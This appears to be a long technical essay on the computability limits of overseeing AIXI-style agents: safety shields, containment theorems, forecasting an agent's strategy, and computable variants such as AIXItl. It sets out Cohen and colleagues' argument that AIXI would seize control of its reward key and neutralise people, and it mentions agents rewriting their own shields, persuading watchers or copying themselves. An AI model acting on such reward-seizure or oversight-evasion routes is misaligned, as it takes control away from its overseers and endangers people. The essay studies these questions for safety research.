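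The statement "there is a safe endless continuation" is literally about infinite sequences, but the arithmetical hierarchy only allows clauses about numbers. König's lemma makes it possible to rephrase the statement in terms of numbers. By this lemma, an infinite tree has an infinite path if every point in it has finitely many branches. *The reverse mathematics of Ramsey-type theorems* (2016) gives the standard proof. The starting point has finitely many branches but infinitely many points beyond it, so at least one branch leads to infinitely many points. Following that branch and repeating the argument at each new point produces an infinite path.

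With finitely many actions, a safe endless continuation exists exactly when, for every $n$, there is a safe sequence of $n$ actions. A program can check each $n$ by trying all $|\mathcal{A}|^n$ sequences, so the statement is $\Pi_1$, with "for every $n$" as its only unbounded quantifier. The same reasoning covers environments that can respond in several ways, if there are finitely many percepts and a program can tell which are possible. The program then checks $n$-step strategies instead of action sequences.

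This equivalence can fail when there are infinitely many actions. Suppose the agent first names a whole number $k$, and harm occurs exactly $k$ steps later. For every $n$ there is a safe sequence of $n$ actions, because the agent can name a number larger than $n$, but every choice eventually leads to harm.

No cleverer method avoids this in general. If actions can be any whole number, deciding whether a safe endless continuation exists is $\Sigma^1_1$-complete. It is as hard as any question that asks whether some infinite sequence satisfies an arithmetical condition, and it lies above every level of the arithmetical hierarchy. By comparison, AIXI's own policy is at worst $\Delta_4$ in that hierarchy.

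*Computability and Tiling Problems* (Carney, 2019) describes the same jump for square tiles with coloured edges, where touching edges must match. Hao Wang used König's lemma to prove that a finite set of tiles can cover the infinite plane if it can cover arbitrarily large finite parts of it. Robert Berger then showed that deciding whether a finite set covers the plane is equivalent to the halting problem. Carney proves that the same question is $\Sigma^1_1$-complete for infinite sets of tiles.

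Only the number of options at each step needs a bound, and that bound may grow from step to step. *On the Complexity of the Grounded Semantics for Infinite Argumentation Frameworks* (2025) applies König's lemma to trees with infinitely many branches after requiring the $n$th entry of each sequence to stay below a bound $g(n)$. If an agent could type a number of up to $n$ digits at step $n$, there would be no overall limit on the number of actions available to it, but the avoidability question would still be $\Pi_1$.

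$\Pi_1$ is the less convenient side of the halting problem for a safety filter, which has to confirm that an action is safe. If harm is unavoidable after an action, a program will eventually detect this when it reaches an $n$ for which no safe sequence exists. If harm is avoidable, the program may search forever without confirming it.

Even when a safe continuation exists, there may be no program that can follow it. Georg Kreisel proved in 1953 that some infinite computable tree with at most two branches at each point has no computable path. *The Prehistory of the Subsystems of Second-Order Arithmetic* (2016) describes an example due to Stephen Kleene, which we can turn into an environment. At each step, the environment presents a statement of arithmetic and the agent answers "true" or "false". The environment also searches through all proofs from the standard axioms, and it causes harm if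 it finds one that contradicts an answer. No program can stay safe forever in this environment, but an agent with a halting oracle can if the axioms are consistent, by answering "true" exactly when a proof exists.

No computable filter can protect an agent in this environment either. Suppose a filter always passed at least one answer, and passed an answer only if harm could still be avoided afterwards. A program could then stay safe forever by running the filter at each step and giving the first answer that passed, but no program can stay safe forever in this environment. An uncomputable agent could, though no computable overseer could make it do so. Whether AIXI would stay safe depends on where it expects its rewards to come from.

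A reliable off switch would solve the problem. If switching off also stops the environment's search, harm can still be avoided after any answer that has not already caused it, so the evaluator only has to look one step ahead. The car has no such switch, because it does not stop within a metre when the engine is turned off at speed 3.

### The containment argument

Alfonseca and colleagues use the halting problem to argue that nobody can contain a superintelligence. They treat the AI as a program $R$ that takes the state of the world $D$ as input. A containment procedure has to prevent $R$ from acting if $R(D)$ would harm humans, and let it act otherwise. This requires a function $\mathit{Harm}(R, D)$ that always halts with the right answer.

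Alfonseca and colleagues then construct a program to show that this function cannot exist. It runs any given program $T$ on an input $I$, then carries out an explicitly harmful operation. Running $T$ is harmless in itself, so the combined program harms humans exactly when $T$ halts on $I$. A correct $\mathit{Harm}$ function would therefore solve the halting problem. To extend the result to superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program and can carry out at least one harmful operation.

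Even an overseer with only one program to worry about may be unable to decide in advance whether it will cause harm. The combined program is a single program, and no algorithm can decide for which of its infinitely many inputs it causes harm. But the overseer doesn't have to decide in advance. They can let the program simulate $T$ for any length of time, and block the harmful operation if the program ever attempts it. This requires an evaluator that recognises the operation, but not one that solves the halting problem. If the harm lies in distant consequences that the evaluator cannot recognise, the overseer faces the same problem as with the button and the falling load.

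The definition of containment is also very strict, because the procedure has to allow every harmless program to run. If that requirement is dropped, a procedure can halt on every input without ever allowing a harmful program, and the theorem implies only that it must block infinitely many harmless cases. (If it blocked only finitely many, listing them as exceptions would turn it into $\mathit{Harm}$.) How much this matters depends on whether the blocked cases include anything people want the system to do.

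Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs, such as train schedulers, but argue that programs restricted in this way couldn't solve society's hardest problems, like epidemics and climate change. Their theorem does not support this judgement about usefulness. They also point out that we run billions of programs without proof that they are harmless, yet are confident that launching a phone app won't start a nuclear war. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

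Alfonseca and colleagues compare the problem to finding busy beavers, the programs of a given size that write the most symbols before halting. No algorithm can identify them for every size, and when Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, about 40 five-state programs were still unresolved. In 2024, an online collaboration settled all the remaining five-state cases with a computer-checked proof. Each new size may need new ideas, but the five-state case was solved even though the general problem is undecidable.

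### Agents that always halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but stress that this limit need not hold for a restricted class of AIs. They propose building AI systems only from parts that always halt. An ordinary neural network always halts because it performs a fixed number of operations on each input. If its inputs are $L$ bits long, a program can decide whether it is aligned by testing all $2^L$ of them, though this is usually infeasible in practice.

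Melo and colleagues' more practical suggestion is to run a judge on each output and replace any output it rejects with one it approves. They require a model that always halts, so that the judge has something to examine. AIXI is not a halting program, but its definition gives the judge an action to examine at every step.

The guarantee weakens when an agent calls a language model in a loop, because the loop may never end even if each call halts. To restore the guarantee, Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the system into a final state. They suggest a limit of around $2^{80}$ steps, rather than something like $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$, and about 32 final states, so that human specialists can examine each one. At a billion steps per second, $2^{80}$ steps would still take 38 million years, so the problem would be finite but still unmanageable.

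They also suggest giving the agent a utility function $U(t, s) = R(s) - C(t)$, in which the cost $C(t)$ of running until time $t$ eventually exceeds any reward $R(s)$. This gives the agent a reason to stop if stopping ends the cost and the agent really maximises $U$, but a counter outside the agent requires neither assumption.

Melo and colleagues say that an agent that halts need not be aligned, and that halting only makes alignment decidable. This decidability holds only for a judge that examines outputs. The robot with the button acts once, but even if it then switched itself off for good, whether its action leads to harm would still be undecidable in general, because the computer keeps running. To make the consequences decidable, the overseer would also need an environment that halts or has finitely many states.

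### Certifying systems that change

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies that restricting the AI to finite, halting machines does not help enough. He grants that a program can check any one fixed finite system by exhaustive search, though the search may be infeasible. But Trakhtenbrot's theorem (1950) implies that no program can verify every property that holds across all finite systems. A finite structure can record the complete run of any halting program, so the statement "no finite structure records a halting run of this program" is true exactly when the program runs forever.

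An overseer with one robot in one warehouse does not need a certificate that covers all finite systems. Gumbau Mezquita argues that the overseer does need one if the AI can rewrite itself, because nobody knows which system it will become. He represents self-modification as a function $\Phi$ that turns each program into its successor. He proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its successor has the same safety status. He concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour eventually stops changing.

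That conclusion is stronger than the theorem, which rules out a method that works for every starting program but leaves open whether a proof exists for a particular one. Suppose a program counts as safe if it always gives a numerical answer and the answer is never 7, and suppose that each self-modification adds 2 to every answer. A program that always answers 5 is safe, but its successor answers 7. This $\Phi$ satisfies the conditions of the theorem, so no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next step preserves its status. But a system that starts by always answering 0 will then answer 2, 4, 6 and so on, so it never answers 7, even though it never stops changing.

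Gumbau Mezquita also considers verifiers that test a system on finitely many inputs and approve it if all the results are correct. For any such verifier, he constructs a series of systems that pass every test but misbehave on some other input. This is a serious problem for testing in advance, but a filter that runs alongside the system checks each output before it takes effect, including outputs for inputs that were never tested. The construction also doesn't cover verifiers that analyze the system's code, as the proof about even numbers does.

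A related danger is that a system may act in its new form before the verifier has finished checking it. Gumbau Mezquita notes that the remedy is to make the system wait, which slows it down. A filter that holds back each action until it has checked it causes the same kind of delay.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* likewise argues from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. This makes the AI's actions harder to forecast, but the filter on the car does not rely on forecasting them.

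Gumbau Mezquita counts shielding among the ways to escape his results, with the drawback that the agent loses any action the monitor's restricted language cannot describe. He also accepts that it is an empirical question whether a particular system ever does what its verifier would miss. If a shield is built on a finite model, its guarantee still covers an agent that rewrites itself, because rewriting only changes how the agent chooses actions. But if the agent can also rewrite the shield, the model has to include the states in which the shield no longer works, and the elimination has to treat those states as harmful from the start.

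## Predicting and understanding AIXI's long-run strategy

A shield can keep a car on the road whatever the driver does, but only if somebody has a good model of the road. An overseer who lacks one, or who will be away for the next thousand steps, may want a strategy forecast, which predicts what AIXI itself will do in histories that have not happened yet. For the robot that stacks parcels in front of the door, a forecast has to cover where the fortieth parcel will go if somebody has moved the first ten.

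A complete forecast gives an action for every sequence of percepts that might arrive. With ten possible percepts, a twenty-step forecast has about $10^{19}$ entries. Most overseers would accept a less detailed forecast, such as the actions AIXI will take in the environment it faces, or just whether the door will end up blocked.

### Why no program forecasts every history

A complete forecast includes AIXI's next action, so a program that produced a complete forecast after every history would compute AIXI, which no program can do. Leaving out the near future doesn't make the forecast computable. Suppose a program skipped the next nine actions and forecast only the tenth, for every way the steps in between might go. To find AIXI's action after a history of 25 steps, we could give the program the first 16 steps and look up its forecast of the tenth action given the nine steps that followed.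 A finite table could supply the actions for histories shorter than nine steps, which this method doesn't cover.

Knowing the environment is not enough to predict AIXI's actions either. If every observation is the same and every reward is 0, the overseer knows everything about the run except the actions, yet no program can print the actions of discounted AIXI. Any program that watches this run and predicts each next action must also make infinitely many mistakes. If it made none after step one million, for example, we could add a table of the first million actions and print the whole run. The proof does not show that the mistakes are common, so a program might still be right 999 times in 1,000.

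For versions of AIXI that are limit computable, a program's guesses eventually settle on the right action, but an overseer can't tell when they have. This problem is worst for long forecasts. A forecast of where the robot will be after 1,000 steps requires the guesses for all 1,000 actions to be final. If the guess for step 3 changes from "left" to "right", the rest of the forecast may describe an aisle that the robot never enters.

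A computable policy can come close to AIXI in value and still be useless for predicting AIXI's long-run behaviour. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, consider a policy that copies AIXI's first $k$ steps from a table and then repeats one arbitrary action forever. With the discount $\gamma_t = 0.99^t$, a table covering 459 steps brings the policy's value at the start within 0.01 of AIXI's in every environment. After step 459 the two policies may choose entirely different actions, because rewards that late add very little to the value at the start.

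### What there is to inspect

An overseer who wanted to forecast an ordinary program's behavior could read its source code. AIXI has no source code, because no program implements it, so the overseer would have to rely on its definition, the reference machine and its actions so far.

If someone had a device that computed AIXI's actions, the overseer could use it to predict what AIXI would do. AIXI's choice depends only on the history, so its response to an imagined history is what it would do if that history occurred. Following one imagined run takes one query per step. However, the overseer needs a model of the environment to imagine the right histories, and the device gives actions without reasons. It might show that the robot will block the door, but not what the robot expects to gain.

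AIXI's definition is also short for such a powerful agent. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) shows that no computable predictor can combine brevity and power in this way. His predictors are programs that read the bits of a sequence so far and guess the next one. A predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it, although nobody may know when it has made the last one. The complexity of a sequence or a predictor is the length of the shortest program for it. Legg proves that a predictor that learns every computable sequence of complexity up to $n$ must have a complexity of at least $n$, up to a fixed constant.

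For any predictor $p$, the proof uses a program that runs $p$ at each step and outputs the opposite of its guess. The predictor is wrong about every bit of the resulting sequence, and the program is only slightly longer than $p$. If $p$ has 500 bits and the extra instructions take 50, the sequence has complexity at most 550. No 500-bit predictor can therefore learn every sequence of complexity up to 1,000.

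Predictors only slightly longer than $n$ bits exist. One stores the number of programs of up to $n$ bits that keep producing output forever. It runs all programs of that length in parallel until that many have produced enough bits, then predicts with one that fits the data. But Legg also proves that, for large enough $n$, a consistent formal system cannot prove that any particular predictor learns all these sequences. If it could, a short program could find a very complex predictor by searching for the proof, which is impossible. He estimates that the limit is around $n = 1{,}000$.

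Legg's theorem has less bearing on predicting AIXI than it may seem to. It covers only computable sequences, and no predictor, however complex, works for an incomputable run of AIXI. The theorem also concerns predictors that must handle every sequence up to a given complexity, whereas AIXI's overseer has only one agent to predict. A single sequence can be complex and still easy to learn. If a sequence consists of a thousand random bits followed by endless zeros, a predictor that always guesses 0 will make no mistakes after the first thousand bits.

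Legg goes further and shows that one short predictor learns every sequence whose $n$th bit some program can compute in fewer than $2^n$ steps once $n$ is large enough. So only sequences that take extremely long to compute demand complicated predictors. A robot with real hardware doesn't produce such sequences, because it has to choose each action in a reasonable time. The short predictor is impractical, though, because at step $n$ it runs all programs of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps each.

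The theorem has more to do with what agents must be like inside. A reinforcement-learning agent has to predict its environment, so Legg concludes that very powerful computable agents must be complicated. *Glass box learners want to be black box* connects this with language models. The code that trains them is fairly simple, but the trained model, which does the learning that users see, is not. The essay concludes that a short, elegant learning algorithm need not be safe, because it may turn into something that looks like noise. Legg's theorem does not establish that last step, because something can be very complex by his measure and still be easy to read, as a telephone directory is.

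### When one AIXI meets another

AIXI is no better placed than a human overseer to predict what another AIXI will do. Suppose two AIXI robots share a warehouse, and each can see what the other does. No program computes the other robot's actions, so each robot's environment is generally outside the class of environments it considers. The theorem that AIXI's expectations about its own rewards converge to the truth therefore no longer applies.

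Game theorists had already met this difficulty. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players in a repeated game learn to predict one another if each gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, a condition called a grain of truth. But the other players are also choosing their best strategies given their own beliefs. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains a player's best reply when the player is uncertain which strategies in the class the others use.

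*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes a class of strategies that works for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players either cooperate or defect. Defecting always earns a player more in that round, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Each strategy in the class cooperates until a fixed round, or until the opponent defects if that happens first, and then defects forever. A player who is fairly sure that the opponent will first defect in round 10 may do best by defecting from round 9, and this strategy is also in the class. The class is tiny and suits only this game. The class of all strategies contains every best reply, but it is too large for a prior that gives each strategy a positive weight.

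Their general solution uses reflective oracles, which can answer questions even about programs that consult them. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it is more likely to go left or right, then does the opposite of the answer. Any fixed answer would be wrong, so the oracle answers at random, with probability 1/2 for each direction. The program then goes left half the time, and neither answer is false. If a program might hang, the oracle divides the probability of hanging among the possible outputs, so every strategy always yields an action.

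The class of strategies that programs can play with such an oracle includes all computable strategies and the best replies for every reasonable prior over the class. The limit computable oracle in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* covered only programs with two possible outputs, and Wyeth and colleagues extend it to any finite number of outputs. They also repair the earlier solution, which they say did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem.

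If the players know they are repeating a particular game, they converge on an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain more than a small amount by switching strategy. Players who don't know the game can use Thompson sampling, which means picking a hypothesis at random according to their current beliefs and acting for a while as if it were true. Wyeth and colleagues prove that some limit-computable strategies of this kind work in every computable game, in the sense that for any $\varepsilon > 0$, the probability that a player's strategy is within $\varepsilon$ of a best reply approaches 1.

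An ideal agent can have consistent beliefs about its equals, but standard AIXI can't because of the class of environments it uses. An overseer still can't reliably forecast the ideal agent's strategy, because such strategies are only limit computable. Even perfect knowledge of an equilibrium may reveal little about the next move. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, both players choose at random in equilibrium.

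### Versions of AIXI that anyone can forecast

An overseer may still be able to forecast AIXI's behavior in particular cases, even though no program can forecast it after every history. No general method can decide whether an arbitrary program behaves like a calculator, as Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in an essay for the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest, but engineers still build reliable calculators.

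Leike and Hutter give a striking example for AIXI. They take any computable policy $\pi$ and construct a universal mixture that makes AIXI follow it. Suppose $\pi$ tells the warehouse robot to patrol by repeating "forward, forward, left". Let $\xi$ be an ordinary universal mixture, and let $\nu$ be an environment that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the robot patrols. The first time the robot does anything else, $\nu$ gives it a reward of 0 forever. The new mixture is

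$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the weights are 0.5 and 0.005, or about 0.99 and 0.0099 after rescaling to sum to 1. Deviating from the patrol has value 0 under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so its overall value is at most about 0.0099. Patrolling has the same value under both, and if that value is above 0.01, patrolling is the only optimal action, even if some other strategy has value 0.9 under the ordinary mixture.

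The robot never finds out that its fear is unfounded, because $\nu$ and $\xi$ predict the same percepts while it patrols, so no observation can shift the weights between them. Leike and Hutter call this the dogmatic prior, because the agent conforms to an arbitrary ideology for fear of going to hell. The agent disobeys only when it expects almost no reward from obeying.

An overseer who knows about the prior can predict the robot's actions by running $\pi$, as long as the expected reward stays above $\varepsilon$. For any fixed number of steps, a small enough $\varepsilon$ guarantees this, because there are only finitely many possible histories and patrolling has a positive expected reward after each. The designers could therefore build an AIXI that patrols for its first million steps whatever it observes.

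This AIXI is still incomputable. If every reward is 0, it must eventually abandon the patrol, because no program can print its run of actions, and a three-word loop could print an endless patrol. The forecast that it will keep patrolling is reliable while the rewards are good enough but fails when they are too low, which may be when an overseer needs it most.

The same construction shows that if AIXI has a finite lifetime, every policy is the optimal one for some reference machine. Someone who knows that an agent is AIXI with a lifetime of 1,000 steps, but doesn't know its reference machine, therefore cannot rule out any sequence of 1,000 actions. Leike and Hutter also construct a machine that scrambles the agent's actions with random bits before they reach the environment, so that no action is better than any other during the agent's lifetime. With this machine, if ties always go to the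 first action on the list, the overseer can predict without any calculation that the agent will take that action at every step.

Leike and Hutter regard such machines as unnatural, but there is no agreed definition of a natural one. One proposal is to require that the machine can simulate an ordinary machine with a short extra program. The dogmatic machine passes this test, because for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the extra program takes only 7 bits. Leike later showed that the problem arises even when the mixture is not in its own class of environments. His version gives each environment a twin that punishes disobedience and has a much higher weight.

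Exploration can correct the dogmatism. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling as one way to add it. A robot that sometimes acts on the hypothesis that leaving the patrol is harmless will discover that it is. Its long-run success then becomes easier to forecast, though its individual actions become harder to forecast because they depend on random draws.

### Would AIXI take control of its reward?

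The best-known forecast about AIXI is that it would try to seize control of its own reward. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, argue for this from AIXI's definition, without calculating any of its actions. Suppose an operator presses a key to reward the agent for completing a task. Their argument, which is informal, has these premises:

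- A probabilistic Turing machine, which is a program that can toss coins, can simulate the world. AIXI's class then contains the hypothesis that its reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer.
- This hypothesis is true, so it will probably come to dominate AIXI's beliefs.
- Some policy would let AIXI take over the world and give itself the maximum reward from then on.

If all three hold, AIXI would find that policy and carry it out. Taking over includes neutralising anyone who could later interfere, namely people.

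A small calculation shows how much depends on the second premise. Suppose the robot can earn an average of 0.6 per step by delivering parcels. If rewards come from the key, attempting a takeover has a 90 per cent chance of earning 1 per step from then on and otherwise earns nothing, so it is worth 0.9 per step on average. If rewards come from the deliveries themselves, suppose a takeover earns nothing. A robot that assigns probability $p$ to the key then expects $0.9p$ per step from the attempt, which exceeds 0.6 only if $p$ is more than two-thirds.

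As long as the operator presses the key after every delivery and at no other time, the two hypotheses predict the same rewards. More data of this kind can't distinguish them, so their relative weight depends on AIXI's prior. Leike and Hutter stress that AIXI learns to predict the value of its own policy but may never learn the value of actions it does not take. The hypotheses' predictions differ once the operator makes a mistake. For example, if the operator forgets to press the key after even one delivery, the simplest delivery hypothesis is refuted. A long enough run would probably contain such mistakes, which makes the second premise plausible for an ordinary reference machine.

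The forecast that AIXI would attempt a takeover isn't plausible for every universal Turing machine that could define its prior. A dogmatic prior in favour of patrolling would prevent a takeover for as long as patrolling yielded enough reward, even if AIXI was certain where its reward came from. Because AIXI's definition leaves the choice of machine open, the forecast also needs the assumption that the prior does not strongly discourage the attempt.

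The first premise only requires simulating everything except AIXI, because an environment receives AIXI's actions as input. A second AIXI in the world would still cause the trouble described above. The third premise concerns the world and the agent's outputs. If AIXI can only press one of ten buttons and the buttons control nothing but a conveyor belt, there may be no policy that leads to a takeover. To rely on this, an overseer has to be sure that AIXI couldn't persuade anyone watching the belt to help.

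The argument also depends on AIXI giving weight to rewards far enough in the future for a takeover to increase its total reward. Cohen and colleagues use this to design a variant, BoMAI, which they predict would not attempt a takeover. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with an operator. It maximises reward only for the current episode, and opening the door ends the episode. By the time BoMAI can influence anything outside, it has received all the episode's rewards, so that influence can't increase them. A human mentor chooses the actions during some episodes, more often when BoMAI expects to learn a lot from this.

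Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor. Under an assumption that they test empirically, they also prove that BoMAI's world model eventually reflects that interfering with the outside world does not affect its reward. Like AIXI, BoMAI cannot be run in practice. But the comparison shows how someone who cannot predict any of an agent's individual actions can still predict a broad feature of its strategy from its horizon and surroundings.

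### Knowing the outcome but not the moves

We cannot tell from the reward-control argument when or how AIXI would act. It might send a persuasive message, copy itself onto other computers or do something nobody has thought of. Researchers call this Vingean uncertainty, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. We may be able to predict what a more intelligent agent will achieve even though we cannot predict its moves.

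The Go program AlphaGo is the usual example. Suppose an observer has a 0.3 probability of guessing each of its moves correctly, independently of the others. The chance of guessing 100 moves in a row is about $5 \times 10^{-53}$, yet the observer can be almost certain that AlphaGo will beat an amateur, because they know it is designed to win and plays well.

For AIXI, the first half of this knowledge is exact, because AIXI maximises expected reward by definition. Its competence is less certain. AIXI does not always come to act optimally, even in computable environments, because it may stop exploring too soon. With a dogmatic prior, it could predict only every third bit of a sequence correctly, which is worse than random guessing. A forecaster who expects AIXI to succeed is therefore assuming something about its prior.

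Knowing the outcome may also not be enough for the overseer. In Go, a win counts the same whichever moves lead to it. But a warehouse robot can deliver every parcel by driving around the staff or by running them over, and an overseer who can predict only that the parcels will arrive doesn't know whether the robot will hurt anyone.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that prediction is the most fundamental problem in AI safety, and that aligning an AI's values with ours requires solving it first. They say that to make a system safe, we have to predict whether its behaviour will tend to produce acceptable outcomes. They deny that knowing its goals would be enough. If a goal is just a summary of what the system tends to do, we need to predict its behaviour before we can know the goal. If the system acquired the goal in training, we can't be sure what it learned. A robot trained to find a red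 square in a maze might instead learn to prefer red floors, and start painting the ground once it has access to paint. They grant that engineering a goal into the system would solve the problem, but consider this a fantasy for any AI that people are likely to build.

They grant the case of AIXI because its goal is part of its definition. Even so, the reward-control argument needed three further premises to forecast AIXI's behavior from that goal. Knowing an agent's goal narrows down what it will do, but how much depends on what else the forecaster knows about the world and the agent's prior.

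Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also suspect that nobody can solve the prediction problem for highly intelligent systems. They argue that no intelligent system can know for certain what it will decide before it has deliberated. They conclude that no simple algorithm can predict whether a sufficiently intelligent system will behave safely, because the system could run such an algorithm on itself and learn the result in advance.

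Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that the first premise rests on intuition and that the argument does not cover predictions that are merely probable. People often predict their own decisions with confidence, for example that they will not have ice cream for dinner. For probable predictions, the two appeal to Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's good regulator theorem, which they take to mean that anything that controls a system must contain a model of it. A controller able to control a superintelligence might then be as dangerous as the superintelligence.

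The shield for the car is a counterexample to that use of the theorem, because it models speeds and distances but not the driver. An overseer has to know something about outcomes, as Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say, but can know it without predicting which action the agent will choose. Their argument is stronger where nobody can build a shield, because the overseer then has to rely on predicting what the agent is likely to do.

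They also suspect a trade-off between intelligence and predictability. The dogmatic AIXI seems to fit this, since anyone can forecast its patrol, and Leike and Hutter prove that some dogmatic priors push AIXI's score on a standard measure of intelligence almost to the minimum. The measure is a policy's expected reward across all environments, with simpler environments counting for more. But the policy that copies 459 steps from a table scores within 0.01 of the maximum, and anyone with the same table can forecast it perfectly. A highly intelligent policy can therefore be predictable, at least by this measure. However, nobody knows how to obtain the table, and a forecaster who used it would be no simpler than the agent.

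Other researchers find it much less mysterious that we can't work out what an AI will do. For practical purposes, they treat uncertainty about a calculation too long to carry out like any other uncertainty. A neuroscientist might be able to record every neuron in someone's brain but have no time to run her best model on all the data. She would then predict the person's next words from a few coarse features, exactly as she would if her sensors were coarse. Similarly, engineers can run a neural network on any particular input but don't know which inputs it will receive, so they test it and generalise, as scientists do with any complicated system.

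The comparison is weaker for AIXI, because nobody can run it on even one chosen history. An overseer could still watch it and keep statistics. An incomputable sequence of actions may follow a simple pattern almost all the time. An overseer who has seen the robot deliver parcels for 10,000 steps has some reason to expect another delivery.

Such evidence is weakest when circumstances change. Suppose the operator has been at the keyboard for all 10,000 steps and goes home at step 10,001. Judging by its record, the robot will carry on delivering parcels. But if AIXI believes that its reward comes from the key, and the key is now unguarded, we have reason to expect something else, based on AIXI's definition. An overseer who relied only on the record would miss this, even though it can be forecast without computing any of AIXI's actions.

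## Computable versions of AIXI and evaluators weaker than the agent

Any agent that people can build is a program, so an overseer with a copy of it can run the copy on the current history and read off the next action before the real agent takes it. This is impossible with AIXI. (If the agent uses random numbers, the copy needs the same ones.) With a model of the environment, the overseer can also run the copy for a thousand steps to forecast further ahead. The remaining obstacle is that running the copy takes as much computation as running the agent, and the overseer may have far less computing power.

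Theorists have designed several computable stand-ins for AIXI. One could stop the limit computable epsilon-optimal agent after an hour and take its current guess, but there would be no guarantee that the guess was good. Hutter's AIXItl has a performance guarantee.

### How AIXItl chooses

Hutter described the main idea of AIXItl in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, and gave the full algorithm in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. The "t" and "l" stand for limits on computing time and program length, which he writes as $\tilde{t}$ and $\tilde{l}$.

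A more obvious design would keep AIXI's formula but drop every environment whose program is too long or too slow, which would make the mixture computable. But the agent would still have to search through every possible future, and Hutter considers this useless in practice. In chess, he can only show that such an agent beats players who also try out every line of play, and those players play very badly when given a reasonable amount of time.

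AIXItl searches through policies instead. Each candidate is a program that reads the history and returns an action, along with a claim about how much reward it will earn from then on. AIXItl follows the candidate with the highest claim. This would be a terrible rule if candidates could claim anything, so AIXItl only admits a program $p$ if there is a proof that it never overstates its value:

$$w_p(h) \leq V^p_\xi(h) \quad \text{for every history } h$$

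Here $w_p(h)$ is the claim and $V^p_\xi(h)$ is the total reward that AIXI's universal mixture $\xi$ predicts for someone who follows $p$. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Go through every string of $l_P$ bits and keep those that prove, in a fixed formal system, that some program never overstates its value.
2. Discard any of these programs that are longer than $\tilde{l}$ bits.
3. Allow each remaining program $\tilde{t}$ steps of computing per decision. If it has not answered by then, count its claim as 0.
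4. Run all the remaining programs on the history so far.
5. Take the action that the program with the highest claim recommends.
6. Receive a percept, add it to the history and go back to step 4.

Suppose three programs remain. One outputs "forward" with a claimed value of 0.3, another "left" with 0.55, and the last "right" with 0.5. AIXItl goes left. The last program might have earned 0.8, even though a claim of only 0.5 could be justified.

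A candidate program's claim can be provable because a program can approximate the predicted total reward from below. The candidate can simulate environments for a fixed time, add up the reward found so far and output that amount as its claim. Further simulation could only increase the total, so it is easy to prove that the claim is not too high. With more time, such claims come as close as we like to the best possible value. This method cannot prove upper limits, so AIXItl doesn't require a proof that its action is the best one.

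Hutter proves that AIXItl's claim is at least as high as that of any program within the limits whose proof fits into $l_P$ bits. Each decision takes on the order of $2^{\tilde{l}} \cdot \tilde{t}$ steps. If programs can have up to 100 bits and each gets one second, a single action could take $2^{100}$ seconds, or about $4 \times 10^{22}$ years. The search for proofs happens only once, but it takes about $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$ steps. That is more than $2^{1000}$ steps if proofs can have up to 1,000 bits, which is only about 125 characters.

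Hutter lists further weaknesses of AIXItl. A program may choose good actions without being able to justify a high estimate of its own expected reward, or the proof that it never overestimates this reward may be too long or may not exist. AIXItl can also switch programs at every step, so a program may have to continue a plan that another one started, which is hard in the same way as taking over a stranger's chess game in the middle.

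AIXItl's proof checker is a simple evaluator that can vet programs far more sophisticated than itself, but it vets only their reward estimates. It will accept a program that plans to seize control of the reward if there is a proof that doing so yields high reward.

A computer that runs AIXItl would also affect the world in ways that its action set leaves out. In one thought experiment, a robot and a partner each earn 2 if they cooperate. The robot can earn 3 by exploiting the partner, but finding out how takes a long calculation that heats up its processor. The partner watches the temperature and refuses to cooperate with a hot robot, so both earn 1. A robot that runs AIXItl is always hot, because it runs all its candidate programs at every step and cannot choose to stop. An overseer who checks only the listed actions would miss effects such as this heat.

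### Versions with fewer limits or lower costs

Katayama (2019), in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, removes the limit on program length. He describes environments in programming languages in which every program halts. The computation of each percept therefore always finishes, and the agent can calculate the value of every action to any accuracy, even though it considers infinitely many environments. If two actions had exactly the same value, the agent could still compare them forever. Katayama therefore adds random digits far down in the weight of each environment, which reduces the probability of an exact tie to zero.

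No such language can describe every computable environment. One omitted environment runs a copy of Katayama's agent and rewards only actions that differ from the copy's choice. If the agent gave this environment any weight, the contradiction used to prove AIXI incomputable would arise again.

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) describes the first approximation of AIXI that people could run. It replaces the universal mixture with a mixture of simple models, each of which predicts the next bit from up to 96 recent bits. For each decision, the agent samples 500 futures, looking between 2 and 12 steps ahead, instead of examining every future. It was tested on nine small problems, including tic-tac-toe, simplified poker and a version of Pacman where the player sees only a small part of the maze, and did at least as well as two competing algorithms. The agent ran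 on an ordinary server, so anyone with a similar machine could have predicted its moves by running a copy.

### What an agent loses by being computable

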